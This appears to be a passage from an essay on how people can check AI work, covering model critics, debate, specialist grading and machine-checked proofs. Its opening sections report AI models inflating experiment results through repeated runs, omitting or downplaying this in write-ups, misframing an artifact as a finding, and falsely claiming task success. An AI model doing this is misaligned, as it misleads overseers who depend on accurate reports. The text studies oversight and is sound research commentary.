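Newer models can run whole experiments, and some of their reports have contained the kind of flaw that lawyers are supposed to expose in court. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours each on specialized chips to invent a better way of training language models. Neither came close to matching the gains of a technique that human researchers had recently published.

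Both models' reported results were nevertheless inflated because the models had repeated nearly identical training runs. Suppose a technique is useless and its scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 1 point. The best of ten runs will score about 1.5 points above the technique's true average. The technique will then look like an improvement unless the competing method also gets ten runs.

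In its working record, Fable 5 described the repeated runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Its final write-up mentioned the runs only in passing and only for some results, and Sol's didn't mention them at all. The mock jurors knew the facts that made a study flawed, but someone who read only Sol's write-up could not have found this problem, however much they knew about research. Epoch's staff found it by checking the results and the working records.

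In another case, the report contained a clue to the flaw. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra limited the length of other models' output too strictly, so 22 percent of the runs could not return any answer. Astra presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. This is a construct validity problem, because those runs measured the length limit instead of the models' ability. A reader who has run similar experiments would probably wonder about so many empty answers, but others might accept the finding.

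A model's statement that it has finished a task is also poor evidence that it has. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) measured how often AI agents signaled success on tasks they had failed. On one set of tasks, the rate ranged from about 30 percent for two Anthropic models to more than 50 percent for the worst models. On another set, the overall rate was 75.8 percent. The rate was only 3 percent in a telephone-support setting where the simulated customer could check whether the problem was solved, but that setting differed in other ways, so the checking may not explain the lower rate.

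Other experiments show people a model's answer while they make their own judgment. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters checked whether statements were true. When they saw the model's verdict, evidence and reasoning, they did worse than unaided raters on the statements the model had got wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found less harm. On 122 questions the model was unsure about, seeing its top two answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points when the model was right and by 5.3 points when it was wrong, though the smaller gain could be chance. People still adopted the model's wrong answers more often than not.

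Two recent studies are more favorable to human judgment. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people reviewed cases in which a court can rule against a defendant who never responded, and an AI assistant advised them on each legal requirement. They followed some of its bad advice but caught most of its mistakes. On most requirements, people with the assistant did better than people alone or the assistant alone.

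*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied quiz teams that could consult two AI systems. Wrong advice led teams to abandon a correct answer only 1.7 percent of the time, while they passed up correct advice on 3.9 percent of the occasions when it would have helped. But when both systems gave the same wrong answer, teams with a correct answer abandoned it more than 10 percent of the time. Agreement between two models is a reasonable cue only if they make different mistakes, which matters for any plan to have one model check another.

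### Critiques by a second model

A written critique partly serves the same purpose as cross-examination. In court, a lawyer has to notice a flaw before asking about it, and lawyers often don't. An AI critic can search an answer for flaws and show the rater where to look.

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, tested this on computer code at OpenAI. They paid experienced programmers to plant subtle bugs in programs that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug. To keep the bugs hard to find, they asked the programmers to check that an AI critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts. They then trained a model, CriticGPT, to write comments on the code.

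CriticGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs than human reviewers. The reviewers reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about fifty minutes on each program, so haste and inexperience don't explain this well. They were contractors who rated answers for ChatGPT's training, and the researchers thought that some other people could surely beat CriticGPT. CriticGPT also found hundreds of errors in training answers that raters had called "flawless".

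A critic could catch many bugs by flagging everything, which would produce skepticism, so the researchers also recorded trivial complaints and "hallucinated" bugs, problems that didn't exist. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but contained more of these false alarms. Reviewers who edited the critic's comments wrote more complete critiques than reviewers working alone, with fewer invented bugs than the critic produced by itself. They often deleted comments rather than accepting them all.

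This is good evidence that critiques can raise sensitivity, and better than most of the evidence on cross-examination. However, every program in the main tests had a known bug, so the results can't show how often a reviewer with a critic would reject a program that worked. The study also graded the critiques people wrote, whereas raters in AI training mostly have to score the answer. Jurors have sometimes accepted a criticism and kept the same verdict, and raters might similarly accept a critique without changing their score.

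Models have since become much better at this kind of work. *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) found that former journal editors usually preferred AI-written reviews of unpublished papers to reviews by well-paid experts, and an AI judge agreed. But people may prefer a review because it is thorough and constructive, even if it misses the most serious flaw. Human reviewers also often miss major errors, so an AI that outscores them could still overlook a missing control group. To measure this, researchers could plant flaws in some papers, leave others sound, and count the flaws each reviewer reports.

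### Debate before a human judge

In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them, much as jurors do with opposing experts. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested this with questions about science-fiction stories that the models could read but the judges could not. Each question had one right and one wrong answer, and the debaters argued for three rounds. For comparison, other judges questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for the wrong answer half the time.

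| Help available to human judges | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| One adviser | 78% |
| Debate | 88% |

The debates helped judges tell which side was right, which opposing experts have seldom helped jurors do when reaching verdicts. General distrust can't explain the judges' gains, because a judge who distrusted both debaters equally would have to guess.

This may be partly because the debaters could quote the story, and software marked each quotation that matched the text. A judge who couldn't follow an argument could still see which side had real evidence. Jurors have no such check when two experts disagree about whether a study's design is valid.

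The researchers also made the models more persuasive, this time using other models as judges. More persuasive debaters led the judges to the right answer more often, but a more persuasive single adviser led them to it less often. In a debate, both sides' arguments improved, and the side with the truth had an advantage. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that people who use a chatbot usually hear from only one adviser.

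Later results are less impressive. *Human-AI Complementarity* found that debates neither helped nor hurt raters who were checking facts, perhaps because the raters ignored them. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that debates about COVID-19 claims raised people's accuracy by 6.9 points, while a single adviser lowered it by 1.3 points. The advantage of debate over the single adviser was 15.2 points for people who began with mainstream beliefs but only 4.7 points for skeptics, even though skeptics presumably had more beliefs to correct.

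In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used a stronger debater, Claude Opus 4.5, and gave it no private text to quote. Across five experiments, 507 people judged claims about little-known developments in science and technology. In the main experiment, each person chose between two statements, read one debate and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, a statistically significant gain. In the group with a single adviser, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent.

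This gain is hard to interpret because the debate group started below chance. People who guess between two statements are right half the time, so if the debates had only undermined mistaken beliefs and left everyone guessing, accuracy would still have risen from 41 to 50 percent. Over half of the gain could therefore come from lost confidence in wrong beliefs, which resembles the skepticism effect. The other 7.6 points would be sensitivity, but the experiment is too small to establish them. The published percentages fit a group of 92 people, and a group that size would reach 57.6 percent or more by guessing about one time in eleven.

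Combining several people's judgments worked better. Under a weighted voting system, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. Carro and colleagues also say the benefit carried over to related questions the debate hadn't covered, but accuracy there rose only from 50.6 to 58.4 percent, a change that was not statistically significant.

Their review of earlier research suggests that debate has usually helped when the debaters could see a text that the judge could not. Otherwise, judges have not consistently done better with a debate than by answering directly. A debate about a flawed study may resemble the second situation, because the judge can often see all the facts but lacks the knowledge to interpret them. Debaters could supply that knowledge, but the judge would still have to decide which explanation to believe.

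It is also uncertain how long debate would keep working as models improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four ways for a weaker system to oversee a stronger one. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, but all four succeeded less often as the stronger system improved.

### Specialists who grade their own kind of work

The best evidence that people can still find serious faults in the work of leading models comes from specialists. Hong and colleagues describe how Epoch AI gave models tasks its staff do regularly, such as planning research and designing graphics, and graded the output by the standards it applies to employees. In October 2026 the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if a person had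 submitted it.

In the October round, Hong and colleagues found that models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into practical experiments. A second round in November covered newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the employee standard, not even the two that lead Epoch's own index of benchmark results.

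Benchmarks usually reward answers that are easy to score, so they can miss a cluttered chart or a pilot experiment that measures the wrong thing. Epoch's staff knew what the work was for, had done such work themselves and had a list of requirements to check. Jurors had none of these advantages. The results suggest that people with the right knowledge and enough time can catch flaws in current AI work. The detection rate is unknown because nobody planted errors in the output to see how many the graders would miss.

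Graders can also compare an AI's work with a good example. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, human evaluators compared AI work on freelance projects, such as architectural drawings and data analysis, with a paid professional's. Fable 5 matched or beat the professional on 15.8 percent of projects, up from 2.5 percent for the best model when the test launched. A sound example probably helps evaluators for the same reason that a flow chart of a valid experiment helped mock jurors. But this method requires a person who can already do the task well, and someone has to pay for the work twice.

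Specialist grading will also get harder as models improve. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. On tasks where models surpass the specialists, however, graders might report few faults either because the work is good or because its flaws are too subtle for them to notice.

### Proofs that software can check

Every method so far depends on a person carrying out a check properly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* separates two ways this can fail. The check itself may let a false claim through, or the person may do the check wrong. If the first happens with 10 percent of false claims and the second with 15 percent, up to 25 percent of false claims could survive.

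In mathematics, software can nearly eliminate the second problem. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs as a series of exact logical steps. A small program called the kernel accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules and earlier results. Confident wording, fatigue or an appealing conclusion can't make it overlook a missing step.

AI has made checking for invalid reasoning much more important. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. He had produced it with the company's model, Claude. *A Riemann proof made with Claude arrives open to any checker* (Linford, 2026) reports that a draft in ordinary prose ran to more than 250,000 pages. At ten minutes a page, one mathematician working 2,000 hours a year would need about 21 years to read it. The Lean version compiled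 within hours, and anyone can run the check again.

People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what everyone thinks it means, because a perfect proof of the wrong statement would also pass. This resembles a problem of construct validity. The risk is fairly small for the Riemann hypothesis, which takes only a few lines to state. It is greater for the Yang–Mills problem, which concerns the mathematical foundations of particle physics, because the formal version has to capture a whole physical theory. Linford (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* that OpenAI appointed physicists to examine the Lean version of its AI-made proof, and that they affirmed it. The 1,147-page written proof remained unreleased. Experts could concentrate on the definitions and the final statement, which is a much smaller job than following every step.

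Most of the reasoning in this field can't take that form. Software could rerun the calculations in the study of 200 children and confirm that the group who heard misleading questions made more mistakes. It could also prove that a conclusion follows from stated assumptions, including that the two groups differed only in how the interviewer worded the questions. But someone would still have to notice that one group answered questions about the exam and the other about the room.
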